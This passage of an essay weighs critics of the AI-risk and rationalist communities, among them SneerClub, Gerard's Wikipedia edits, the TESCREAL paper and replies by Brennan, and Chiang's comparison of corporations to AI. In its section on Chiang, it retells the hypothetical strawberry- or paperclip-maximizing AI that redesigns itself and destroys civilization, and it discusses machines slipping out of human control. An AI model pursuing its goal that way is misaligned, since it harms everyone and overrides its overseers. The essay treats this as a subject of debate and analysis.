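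When other editors complained of a conflict of interest, Gerard told them to prove it from his edits. Some colleagues defended him. One argued that a conflict of interest would have to run in both directions, and another that Wikipedia's sanctions exist to prevent harm, not to punish. Then an uninvolved administrator protested that the conflict was obvious, and the editors voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander.

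Gerard declined to comment for the investigation, saying that it wouldn't be a productive use of his time and that the public records were available. In an earlier dispute over effective altruism, he had argued that an advocate of a fringe movement and someone who isn't one are not in symmetrical positions. That is a reasonable principle for editing an encyclopedia, where a doctor can be trusted to edit the page on homeopathy. But it doesn't excuse supplying a newspaper with material about a man while editing the encyclopedia's article on him.

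TracingWoodgrains acknowledges that he is not neutral. He has long read and commented on Alexander's work and counts many rationalists as friends. He wrote because Gerard had boasted of giving the Guardian background for a harsh article about a conference that TracingWoodgrains had attended. One reader on the EA Forum thought he understated the connection between LessWrong and neoreaction, and mentioned the party that Curtis Yarvin, the neoreactionary writer, held after the Manifest conference.

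The record of edits is the strongest part of the case, because anyone can check it. It doesn't affect the argument about AI, but it suggests that some of what outsiders have read about the rationalists came from a committed opponent. One LessWrong user described a friend who thought everyone on the site was an idiot because of the basilisk, and who had probably read only the Wikipedia article.

### Where the mockers were right

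Some rationalists, and some readers close to them, have admitted that people who mocked them were right about particular things. The clearest case concerns the physics in Yudkowsky's fan fiction, where the young Harry sees a teacher turn into a cat and protests that this violates the conservation of energy. He claims that breaking that law would also break unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that the probabilities of all possible outcomes always add up to 100 percent.

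A blogger called su3su2u1, a former physicist, attacked this and much else in a series of unkind reviews, and Yudkowsky called the scientific criticisms fake. Several physicists then told him that su3su2u1 was right. Conservation of energy and conservation of probability are separate laws, and physicists often use equations in which a system's energy changes while the probabilities still add up to one, for instance to describe an atom in a laser beam.

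One of those who sided with su3su2u1 wrote a LessWrong post about the episode, *Typical Sneer Fallacy*. The title is the post's term for the mistake of ignoring sincere criticism because it looks like pure malice. According to the post, Yudkowsky eventually granted that he might have misunderstood the physics. One commenter still thought Yudkowsky was basically right and considered "sneer" a fair word for the reviews.

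Alexander made a larger concession over the Culture War thread, a discussion of race, gender and immigration on the subreddit for Slate Star Codex. The thread drew thousands of comments a week, some of them from white nationalists, and SneerClub used the worst ones against him. Early in 2019 he asked the moderators to close the thread, and they moved it to a separate forum. Aaronson had advised him to cut the connection, mainly because he thought it would deprive the sneerers of a weapon. Aaronson still saw some value in a place where people argued calmly with racists.

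Some of Alexander's readers told Aaronson that SneerClub had been right about the thread. One had argued in the thread for more than two years and lost. This reader said that the racists had more people and endless patience, and that other liberals left because they had better things to do. Another admirer of Aaronson's blog had joined SneerClub because its criticisms of the thread seemed fundamentally correct.

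A defender of the thread pointed to surveys in which most of the subreddit's users leaned left. The reader who had given up replied that a survey of users gives everyone equal weight, however much they post. Suppose that 80 left-leaning users write one comment a week each and 20 right-leaning users write ten each. The right-leaning users then produce

(20 × 10) / (20 × 10 + 80 × 1) = 200 / 280 ≈ 71 percent

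of the comments, although they are only a fifth of the users. Someone who reads the thread and someone who reads the survey will come away with opposite impressions, and both will have reported accurately what they saw. The best figures this reader had came from the blog's own comment section, not the subreddit, so they don't settle who dominated the thread. But the point also applies to surveys of LessWrong, which say how many members hold a view and little about how often a visitor will run into it.

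### Whether mockery is evidence

SneerClub refuses most debate, and rationalist arguments can run to tens of thousands of words. Someone with no time to read them might reasonably wonder whether SneerClub's laughter is a useful sign that an argument is bad. Rationalists would normally test this by comparing how often SneerClub would laugh at a bad argument with how often it would laugh at a good one.

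Suppose that the reader starts by giving the argument an even chance of being bad, and that the forum would mock 95 percent of bad rationalist arguments and 90 percent of good ones. After the forum has mocked it, the chance that the argument is bad is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

which is almost no change. If a more selective critic mocked 90 percent of bad arguments and only 30 percent of good ones, the chance would rise to

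0.90 / (0.90 + 0.30) = 0.75

These percentages are invented, but they show that mockery is informative only if the mockers are selective. Aaronson thinks SneerClub is not. He compares it to RoastMe, a subreddit where people post photographs of themselves and invite insults. After a while, he says, a visitor realizes that nobody is too attractive or interesting to be roasted successfully, and the insults lose much of their force. He believes SneerClub would likewise find something contemptible in any remark by a person on its list.

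He exaggerates a little, since the member who went through the rationalist nonprofits' tax returns in 2025 praised some of what was there. But the forum exists to collect things to laugh at, so its members don't post the rationalist essays they find sensible. The absence of posts about an argument may therefore be more informative than mockery of it, though it may only mean that no member read the argument.

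Mockery can also be informative when the opinion behind it is reliable. A LessWrong user once complained that RationalWiki treats mainstream academic opinion as correct and everyone who departs from it as a crackpot or an extremist, but granted that this works quite well in a subject like physics, where academic opinion is usually reliable. On this view, a joke about perpetual motion is worth heeding because physicists have good reasons to reject perpetual motion, even if the person joking can't give them.

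Jokes about AI risk had some support from expert opinion in 2015, when few prominent scientists spoke publicly about extinction. They have much less now that researchers as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton take the danger seriously. Expert opinion is divided, and a reader who wants to rely on it should look at what the experts believe rather than at who ridicules the idea.

Some jokes contain an argument. The SneerClub member's claim that the forum saves eight lives per post makes a point about invented probabilities. A reader can put that point into plain words and check it, and the point holds up. This is probably the best defense of ridicule as criticism, and it fits Schiff's comparison with satire. But it covers only jokes that still make an argument when put plainly, which a remark about someone's appearance or love life does not.

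Yudkowsky doesn't object to all mockery. According to TracingWoodgrains, Yudkowsky once gave RationalWiki detailed advice on its article about cold fusion, a discredited claim about producing nuclear energy at room temperature, and told its editors that "the right to mock has to be earned". He seems to mean that mockers must first understand the subject. By that standard, su3su2u1 had earned the right on the point about energy, but Yudkowsky didn't notice.

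### Judging critics by their motives

Aaronson complained that SneerClub discusses the psychological reasons people think about superintelligence instead of the questions themselves. Yet rationalists often treat SneerClub the same way. Yudkowsky suspected that its members had disordered personalities, and the participant in the LessWrong experiment thought they were seeking status. Aaronson himself wrote that they come across as angry, depressed and pathetic. If it is a mistake to dismiss a fear of AI by diagnosing the people who have it, the same applies to SneerClub's objections.

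Yudkowsky's theory that clubs for sneering attract bullies, even if correct, gives no reason to think that SneerClub is wrong about AI. One of his own examples is a club for sneering at religious people, which he says attracts bullies even though God doesn't exist. SneerClub's members could likewise be unpleasant and still be right about AI.

The case for considering critics' motives is stronger when nobody has checked their claims. A commenter on *Typical Sneer Fallacy* argued that readers can reasonably trust critics less when they are visibly pursuing something other than the truth. Another said that nobody should have to search through a pile of bad points for one good one. This is sensible advice for deciding what to read, but it is very close to Maciej Cegłowski's rule about cult members at the door, and rationalists who judge SneerClub this way can't consistently complain when SneerClub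 does the same to them.

Some LessWrong users have applied this standard to their own side. TracingWoodgrains tells Gerard's life as "a breakup story", in which a man who loved the early internet made LessWrong a scapegoat for what had gone wrong with it. Several readers who welcomed the research disliked this part. One, who had dealt with Gerard online and found him baffling, said that the article documented his behavior in great detail but gave reasons for it that the evidence didn't support. TracingWoodgrains replied that he had marked his opinions as opinions and that people won't read a true story unless it is told well. He later called the criticism good feedback.

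Commenters on *Typical Sneer Fallacy* discussed the problem using an example in which Sally tells Bob that his breath smells. One thought Bob should wait for the sting to pass before he answers, since otherwise he will only look for reasons why she is wrong. Another thought he should ask why she said it, because she might be angry about something else. A third pointed out that people sometimes lie about such things and advised Bob to ask somebody else.

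## The charge that AI-risk belief grew out of eugenics and utopianism

In "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the online journal First Monday in April 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the fear of superintelligence and the drive to build it come from the same set of beliefs. They trace those beliefs to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

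Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google until late 2020. By her account, the company fired her for raising concerns about language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). According to TIME, DAIR studies the poorly paid workers the industry depends on, as well as the beliefs of the people trying to build AGI.

Torres, a philosopher and historian, spent years as a longtermist. In a 2023 discussion with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave three reasons for leaving longtermism. Torres had begun to read scholars who weren't white men, and found the longtermist vision poor compared with theirs. Torres also found the philosophical arguments weaker than expected. Finally, the history of violent utopian movements suggested to Torres that people who expect paradise and judge actions by their results can excuse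 almost anything.

### From one ideology to seven

Torres had already attacked longtermism in a 2021 essay for the magazine Current Affairs. DAIR's reading list, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes the essay's description of longtermism as a "disturbing secular religion" that in practice serves "the social preferences of elites". The essay outlines much of the later paper, including the comparison with religion, the suspicion of powerful backers, and the worry that a vast imagined future makes present suffering look small.

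Gebru wanted to write about eugenics and AGI. When the two began working together, they found that they could hardly mention anyone without listing several movements the person belonged to. Torres proposed an acronym to save space. It covers:

- **Transhumanism**, the view that people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman", perhaps with indefinite lifespans and new senses.
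- **Extropianism**, a libertarian form of transhumanism that Max More and Tom Morrow organized in 1988. It favored limitless growth and free markets. Its institute closed in 2006.
- **Singularitarianism**, the expectation that self-improving AI will bring a "Singularity", after which technology changes too fast for people to follow. Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, predicts this for 2045.
- **Cosmism**, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it in 2010. Posthumans and minds uploaded to computers would spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
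- **Rationalism**, meaning the community around LessWrong.
- **Effective altruism**.
- **Longtermism**.

Most of these descriptions follow Globaia's digest of the paper. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and the next three ideologies variations on it, so the seven ideologies amount to roughly four.

### The argument of the paper

The argument has five steps:

1. The ideologies descend from Anglo-American eugenics.
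2. The same people and funders appear in all of them.
3. They share a vision of utopia, with extinction as the alternative.
4. AGI is the means to that utopia, which is why companies set out to build it.
5. Nobody can properly test a system that is meant to do everything, so the pursuit of AGI is unsafe.

The argument starts with Francis Galton, Charles Darwin's cousin, who founded eugenics in the nineteenth century. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) describes this "first wave" as encouraging people with desirable traits to have children and preventing the "unfit" from having any. A second wave began in the 1990s, after genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.

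The British biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. He hoped that humanity could transcend itself instead of just breeding better humans. Philosophers call the modern position "liberal eugenics" because it leaves the choice to individuals and parents rather than the state. Torres suspects that a liberal program would still restrict freedom in practice. The difference matters much more to someone who thinks the wrong in the old eugenics was forced sterilization than to someone who thinks it was ranking people by worth.

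The connection between Huxley and the later movements is weaker. Effective altruism began with global poverty, and people can buy malaria nets without wanting a posthuman future. Gebru conceded something similar in her discussion with Torres, saying that rationalism and effective altruism don't have to be transhumanist. Throughout the bundle, she saw a habit of maximizing some measure of value.

She and Torres therefore also point to attitudes, particularly a preoccupation with IQ. Globaia's digest mentions 1996 messages in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. In one, Nick Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologized and repudiated the message when it resurfaced in 2023, but he took no position on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying only that the question was outside his expertise.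 Another example is a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organization in the movement, once tested on people in the community. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, people with an IQ below 120 lost points. The system also gave low value to people who worked on poverty or the climate.

One piece of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children until humanity is no longer intelligent enough to sustain an advanced civilization. But he added that IQ scores had been rising, and that evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot. It's fair to criticize him for taking the idea seriously enough to list it, but he didn't think it was an urgent danger.

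These cases all involve real people, some of them influential. They don't show how common such views are, because Gebru and Torres looked for examples rather than taking a sample.

The overlap in people is much easier to establish. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement and helped create longtermism, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky was also an Extropian before he founded LessWrong. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who lent the money for the Lighthaven campus, invested early in DeepMind and helped found two organizations that study existential risk. One of these, the Future of Life Institute, received $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

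In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes the shared utopia, in which people become immortal, live in abundance and fill the universe with trillions of descendants, many of them digital. Torres compares this to Christianity, since the believers expect eternal life and some have paid to have their bodies frozen in the hope of a form of resurrection. In this comparison, AGI would be either the god who brings paradise or a demon who destroys everyone. Because longtermists count so many possible future people, past disasters can look minor to them. Bostrom once called the worst of these "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

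On this account, those who want to speed up AI and those who want to stop it both believe it could lead to paradise, but they disagree about how likely that is. Gebru says the same people keep raising the alarm and then starting companies. In 2023, Elon Musk signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development and soon afterwards announced his own AI company. She thinks he has been consistent, because he warns of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company.

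Gebru was struck by how directly the early literature on AGI connected with transhumanism. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007, and wanted to create what he called transhuman AGI. People with similar hopes then founded or funded DeepMind and OpenAI. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", and the paper concedes that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views.

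Ideology probably explains how the companies started better than it explains what they do now. When DeepMind began in 2010, and OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, AGI was an odd thing to spend money on, and it helped to believe that AGI would transform the universe. AI has since become a huge business, so the remaining investors and engineers would have ordinary reasons to continue even if every transhumanist left the industry.

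The last step of Gebru and Torres's argument is an engineering point. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they contrast systems that have specific uses with "undefined systems" such as AGI. For example, a company that sells software for reading chest X-rays can run it on images that doctors have already diagnosed and count the mistakes, but nobody can draw up a complete list of tests for a product that is supposed to do anything. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

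Someone who rejects the history involving Galton and Huxley can still accept this step. It is also close to MIRI's view that no test in safe conditions can show how a superintelligence will behave once it is free to act. Both views imply that the companies should stop trying to build AGI. But incomplete tests still have value. Inspectors can check whether a laptop's battery catches fire, even though nobody can list everything people will do with the laptop. A rule that allowed only defined tasks would also ban the general-purpose chatbots that many people already find useful.

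Other scholars have taken up the argument. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the eugenics charge among the complaints that AI ethics scholars make about alignment researchers. Gebru and Torres were making the charge before the paper came out. The paper also records a related complaint, that elites are drawn to worrying about extinction because it is the one harm from AI that would reach them too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines the TESCREAL paper with the work of the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western ideas of "Man" leave out Black people. On this reading, people who promise to save humanity can have an idea of humanity that excludes many people.

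### Whether the label fits the people

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by the writer Ozy Brennan, is one of the most detailed replies. Brennan begins by granting that the label is useful to confused outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. But both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange, and both think that intelligent life descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and equal laws.

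Brennan objects that Torres then treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in living forever or settling other galaxies. A shared background also doesn't imply shared aims. The peasant would learn something true about American politics from the phrase "liberal democracy", but it wouldn't help him guess how a senator will vote.

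Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have sprawled until nobody can see the borders between them, and acknowledges that not every member holds the most radical views, but says the most influential members often do. This is a reasonable defense of the label when Torres is discussing Bostrom or Musk. It works less well for the label as a whole, because Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies. Three of the seven are variations on transhumanism, so a single belief can be enough to meet the definition. A LessWrong reader who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities would also meet it.

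Much of the dispute concerns thought experiments. Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for 50 years would be better than an unimaginably large number of people each getting a speck in the eye. Torres cites this to show where "crunching the numbers" leads. Brennan replies that moral philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that nobody has ever had the power to put specks in that many eyes. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in that they sometimes act on the conclusions of moral philosophy, and Brennan admits that this is where the danger lies. Many of them talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument past some point, but Brennan admits that they find it hard to justify the point they choose.

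Torres also objects to "earning to give", taking a well-paid job, even at a harmful firm, to donate the income. Brennan says that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organization, has consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. Torres's example is the trading firm Jane Street. Brennan thinks the work there is useless at worst, and that the money might as well go to medicine for poor children as to a yacht.

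Brennan believes the real disagreement is about facts. For example, Toby Ord, a philosopher and leading longtermist, puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at about one in a thousand. In the same book, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. If these estimates were reversed, the same philosophy would make him a climate campaigner. Brennan thinks a consistent longtermist who wasn't worried about AI would seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes.

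Brennan also directs the charge of utopianism at Torres. In 2021 Torres proposed that humanity should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and elsewhere called for an end to economic growth. For most of history about half of all children died before 15, and Brennan points out that technology and growth changed this. Premature babies and people on ventilators would be among the first to suffer from a serious attempt to stop controlling nature. Brennan acknowledges that Torres may have overstated the position. In the discussion with Gebru, Torres put it more moderately, as a concern for future generations that includes the climate and nuclear waste storage but does not imply a duty to colonize space.

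Torres and Brennan also disagree about using force to restrict AI. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for a 2023 TIME article that supported military strikes on data centers as a last resort, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that Torres also favors a moratorium on AI research, and asks how anyone could enforce it without threatening force. That is a good question, but governments enforce many treaties with inspections and trade sanctions, so a person can support a moratorium and still think Yudkowsky accepts too much risk to enforce one.

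James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, criticize the TESCREAL label from the left. In the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they say they share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms, especially of the elites involved. But they object that the links Gebru and Torres draw between institutions and donors make a set of conflicting philosophies look like the project of a cabal. They say that each philosophy has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore. They want a left-wing futurism that would correct the philosophies' faults, and fear that blanket condemnation stops the left from thinking about new technology at all. They made the case again two years later on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), whose hosts asked them what an alternative to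 "bourgeois futurism" might be.

"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for what Gebru and Torres describe, because a conspiracy needs secrecy and most of their evidence comes from published books, public donations and publicly reported conferences. Hughes and Sennesh have a stronger case when they object that the left is missing from the history. J. D. Bernal, a British physicist and Communist, imagined in 1929 that people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and live in space. His friend J. B. S. Haldane, a biologist who later joined the Communist Party, had predicted in 1923 that most children would one day develop outside the womb. A history that includes Huxley but omits both men makes the tradition look more uniformly elitist than it was.

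### Money, guests and cults

Critics who make the eugenics charge usually also criticize how rationalists and effective altruists behave. On September 18, 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, Torres published a long attack on effective altruism titled *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres (2026) calls the company "basically an EA organization" and warns that the sale will send billions of dollars to the movement. Torres also accuses the movement's leaders of preaching modesty while enjoying luxury, citing a mansion in Oxfordshire that an EA charity bought for $18.5 million.

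The warning about the size of the sums looks right. Anthropic went public two months later, in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever, and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion. A founder who owned 1 percent of the company would then have held $17.5 billion in shares, and a pledge to give away 80 percent would commit $14 billion, though not necessarily to EA causes.

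The most damaging case about money is that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the donor who founded the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He took up earning to give after a conversation with William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement contains some people who do evil things. But that condemnation came after the collapse, and Time magazine reported in March 2023 that several of the movement's leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty years earlier. The warnings were not about stealing from customers, which as far as anyone has shown came later, but they gave the leaders reason to be more careful about taking his money and lending him their good name.

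Gebru has said that Anthropic got most of its early money from Bankman-Fried. His companies invested about $500 million in it in 2022. In 2024 the managers of FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares for more than twice as much, which helped repay FTX's customers.

The charge about race science centers on Manifest, a conference for people who bet on future events. Its organizers rent Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley. The Guardian reported in June 2024 that the campus had hosted speakers with links to eugenics and race science. One of Manifest's speakers was the writer Richard Hanania, who had admitted the year before that he used to write for white supremacist websites under a false name. He said he no longer held those views. The organizers defended their guest list, while some effective altruists who attended complained publicly about it. Outsiders can fairly conclude that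 the organizers tolerate opinions most institutions would not, which is different from sharing them. That difference might not matter much to a Black researcher deciding whether to attend.

The darkest case is the Zizians, a handful of young people, several of them gifted programmers, who gathered around a blogger called Ziz on the fringes of the Bay Area rationalist scene. They mixed rationalist decision theory with strict veganism and an elaborate theory about the two halves of the brain. In 2019 police arrested four of them at a protest outside a retreat of the Center for Applied Rationality, which the group accused of betraying its ideals. By early 2025 the Associated Press and other news organizations had linked the group to six deaths, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Other rationalists had warned people about the group for years.

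Brennan tried to explain such groups in a 2025 article, "Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?" Yudkowsky's early essays suggest that people can learn to think far better than almost everyone else, and that the world needs people who can. Brennan thinks this draws in some readers who want an authority to remake their minds and then give them a part in saving humanity. The community does not offer that, so a few of them find someone who will. Those who end up in trouble tend to live and work with the same small circle of people, cut off from anyone who might tell them that their ideas have become strange. In a December 2025 essay, Torres called the whole effective altruism movement "a dangerous cult". Brennan's explanation fits the evidence better, because most effective altruists have ordinary jobs and argue with one another constantly. But Brennan also thinks the community's own ideas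 helped to cause the problem.

### What an idea's origin can show

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about all of the history, it doesn't follow that superintelligence is safe. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. DAIR's reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and researchers who measure racial bias in software now use the tools that he and his followers built, which doesn't make their findings less true. Sidney Webb and George Bernard Shaw, two leading figures of early British socialism, also supported eugenics, but few people would treat that as an argument against socialist policies such as public ownership of the railways.

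Anyone's ideas can be traced to earlier sources, including those of the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's own language about utopia and apocalypse to Christian theologians of the early and mid-twentieth century. That may well be correct, but where their language came from has no bearing on whether they are right.

The origins of a claim matter more when it rests on someone's judgement and nobody can check it. A reader can examine the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, without knowing anything about the person who proposed it. But if that person also puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, the reader has no calculation to inspect and must decide how far to trust the estimate. It is then reasonable to ask whether the person belongs to a close-knit group, has staked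 a career on the danger, or enjoys the thought of saving the world.

Distrust has a limited effect on the numbers, though. Suppose that a reader would put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent if left alone, and thinks it equally likely that the rationalist's 10 percent is sound and that it is worthless. Averaging the two gives

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

If the reader is 90 percent sure that the estimate is worthless, the result is

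0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 1%

which is still ten times the reader's own figure. To get back to something near 0.1 percent, the reader has to dismiss the rationalist almost completely. And the reader's own figure has to come from somewhere. No amount of history about Galton and Huxley can supply it, because it depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them.

It is also unclear which way the utopian background would bias an estimate. People who hope AI will bring about a technological paradise might be expected to play down its dangers. Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about the Singularity as soon as possible, and grew worried only in the early 2000s. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation for that change of mind. Vanity is a better one, because predicting doom can make someone feel as important as predicting paradise does. Gebru and Torres make this point about both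 camps, and it is a fair reason to discount the most confident estimates, such as MIRI's figure of more than 90 percent.

The origins argument is weakest at explaining people who came to believe in AI risk late and from outside these movements. Torres recalls how hard it was to interest Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, in superintelligence. Both now warn about it. Gebru knew Bengio well and says that he wasn't part of the bundle. She thinks he changed after talking to Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and she wonders whether scientists adopt the fear because they want to feel important. Either could explain the change, but Bengio and Hinton had also watched language models improve much faster than they expected, and it is reasonable to change one's mind in response to new evidence. Their judgement could still be mistaken, but it didn't come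 from the Extropian mailing list.

Josh Marshall, the journalist who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, has made the general point that AI isn't safe just because some of the people who believe it is dangerous are absurd. Someone who finds the talk of digital heavens ridiculous, and the people who engage in it insufferable, still has to work out whether a company could lose control of its systems. Such people sometimes notice a real danger early, partly because they don't mind looking ridiculous.

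Beliefs and conduct are more relevant to who gets a hearing. The writer Faine Greenwood has complained about who gets treated as an expert on AI, and that complaint still applies even if the danger is real. Journalists and legislators have time to hear only a few people and often can't judge the technical arguments themselves. The community's misjudgment of Bankman-Fried gives them some reason to look elsewhere as well. Gebru would start with the people AI has already harmed. She and Torres had heard from a student falsely accused of submitting an essay written by a chatbot. The student didn't know how the detection software worked but knew the accusation was wrong.

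## The socialist argument that the danger is corporate power

Socialist critics think people should fear the owners of AI more than the machines. They argue that a company that answers to investors will use AI to hold down wages, watch its customers and win military contracts if these things are profitable. Solving alignment wouldn't help much with this, because an aligned system does what the company wants. The best-known version of the argument comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who doesn't want to abolish capitalism.

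### Chiang's strawberry picker

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts with an example Elon Musk gave to Vanity Fair, in which an AI built to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilization and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Nick Bostrom's version uses paperclips, and O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, retells it with the AI working for a stationery company. Chiang thinks the story comes from tech start-ups. They already hope to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and end up with a monopoly, so people who work in them find it natural to imagine a superintelligence doing the same.

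The comparison between companies and the strawberry-picking AI works well for indifference. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings. Uber could do this without anyone there disliking the drivers, just as the AI could destroy civilization without disliking it. But the people in a company have other goals and can refuse, leak documents or resign. A company also needs customers, so no board would vote to replace every city with strawberry fields.

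The second likeness Chiang sees between corporations and a superintelligent AI is that both lack "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether one's course of action is a good idea. He used to find it odd that an AI could solve problems beyond any human without having this ability, until he noticed that corporations lack it too. Their managers have it, he says, but capitalism teaches them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides.

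This part of the essay works against his own argument. If a company of intelligent people can understand that its product does harm and go on selling it, then understanding doesn't guarantee restraint, and a machine might not stop either. Scott Alexander makes nearly the same point in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He writes that Facebook "knows" that people value offline friendships, because its employees know it, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

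The third similarity is that nobody outside has control. The AI in these stories has no working off switch, and Chiang says that governments had left the internet almost unregulated. He finds it ironic that people plan to align a superintelligence with human goals when nobody made Facebook or Amazon serve the public good. Still, companies depend on courts, banks and employees that governments have power over. The British East India Company had its own army and kept taxing Bengal during a famine that killed millions around 1770, but Parliament ended its rule over India in 1858. Rationalists fear a machine that no parliament could remove from power. However, Parliament took almost 90 years after the famine to act, which supports Chiang's argument.

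From these likenesses, Chiang concludes that the fear is a projection. He rejects the theory that it is a ploy, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from a distraction, was complacent about AI. Chiang thinks the fear is probably genuine, and that billionaires have created "a devil in their own image" by assuming a superintelligence will stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves.

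Alexander, a psychiatrist, is wary of telling people that they are projecting. Anyone can find such resemblances, and as an example he offers the theory that physicists dreamed up black holes because physics departments suck up money that should go to the humanities. He also points out that the idea of dangerous superintelligence came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that the tycoons adopted it later. He is right about the idea's origin, although the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel was among MIRI's largest early donors. In any case, a resemblance between AI and capitalism can't show that AI is safe. Alexander considers both "non-human optimizers", so he expects them to have something in common.

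Chiang's one argument about the machines themselves is that superintelligence is such a vague notion that it could take almost any form, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician that works only on obscure theorems. A commenter on Slate Star Codex replied that this is reassuring only if most of those forms are safe. Another said that a machine that cared only about theorems would want to turn the atoms in people's bodies into more of its own brain. This is Bostrom's point that more resources help with almost any goal.

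Other commenters thought that Alexander had misread an essay about capitalism as an essay about AI. One argued that companies chasing money are the most likely to build a reckless superintelligence, so a less greedy economy would also be safer from AI. The novelist Charles Stross, who calls corporations "slow AI", uses the comparison to forecast how real AI will behave. This use of the analogy is better than Chiang's because it makes the harm companies do a reason to worry about the machines they build.

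### Donors and the institutions they leave alone

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), makes a related charge against effective altruism, whose donors pay for much of the research on AI risk. Effective altruists usually compare single actions, such as giving out malaria nets, by how much wellbeing each one produces. Crary says this approach neglects the institutions that keep people poor, and draws money and effort away from movements that would change those institutions.

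Some effective altruists reply that nothing in their principles prevents them from supporting such movements. Crary thinks their method does, because they try to judge from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". In her view, a person judging from there can add up suffering but can't recognize that an institution is unjust, which requires knowing its history and what it does to particular groups.

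Crary is right that the history matters, but people can use history and arithmetic together. A historian can explain how American prisons came to hold so many Black men, and an economist can then estimate what a reform would achieve. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker in the EA tradition, funded years of campaigning to reduce the US prison population. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so it is open to another of Crary's complaints, that wealthy foundations decide what counts as a public good with the help of tax exemptions and almost no accountability to voters.

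She thinks longtermism is worse because it encourages rich donors to see themselves as saviours of the world instead of asking how they got rich. She notes that William MacAskill and Toby Ord discuss clean energy and emissions agreements but no deeper change to the economy. She suspects that longtermists rank AI above the climate because a rogue machine looks like something their existing tools could fix. But Ord has a simpler reason, which is that he thinks AI is about a hundred times more likely than climate change to ruin humanity's future. The worldwide halt that MIRI demands would also cost tech billionaires far more than a research grant does.

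In *Defective Altruism* (2022), Nathan J. Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, recalls hearing a graduate student urge a law student to join a corporate firm and donate the earnings instead of becoming a public defender, since someone else would fill that post. Robinson says it would be far more effective to tax the firm's partners. He complains that two leading effective altruist manifestos, by Peter Singer and MacAskill, never mention campaigns such as Justice for Janitors, a union drive among cleaners.

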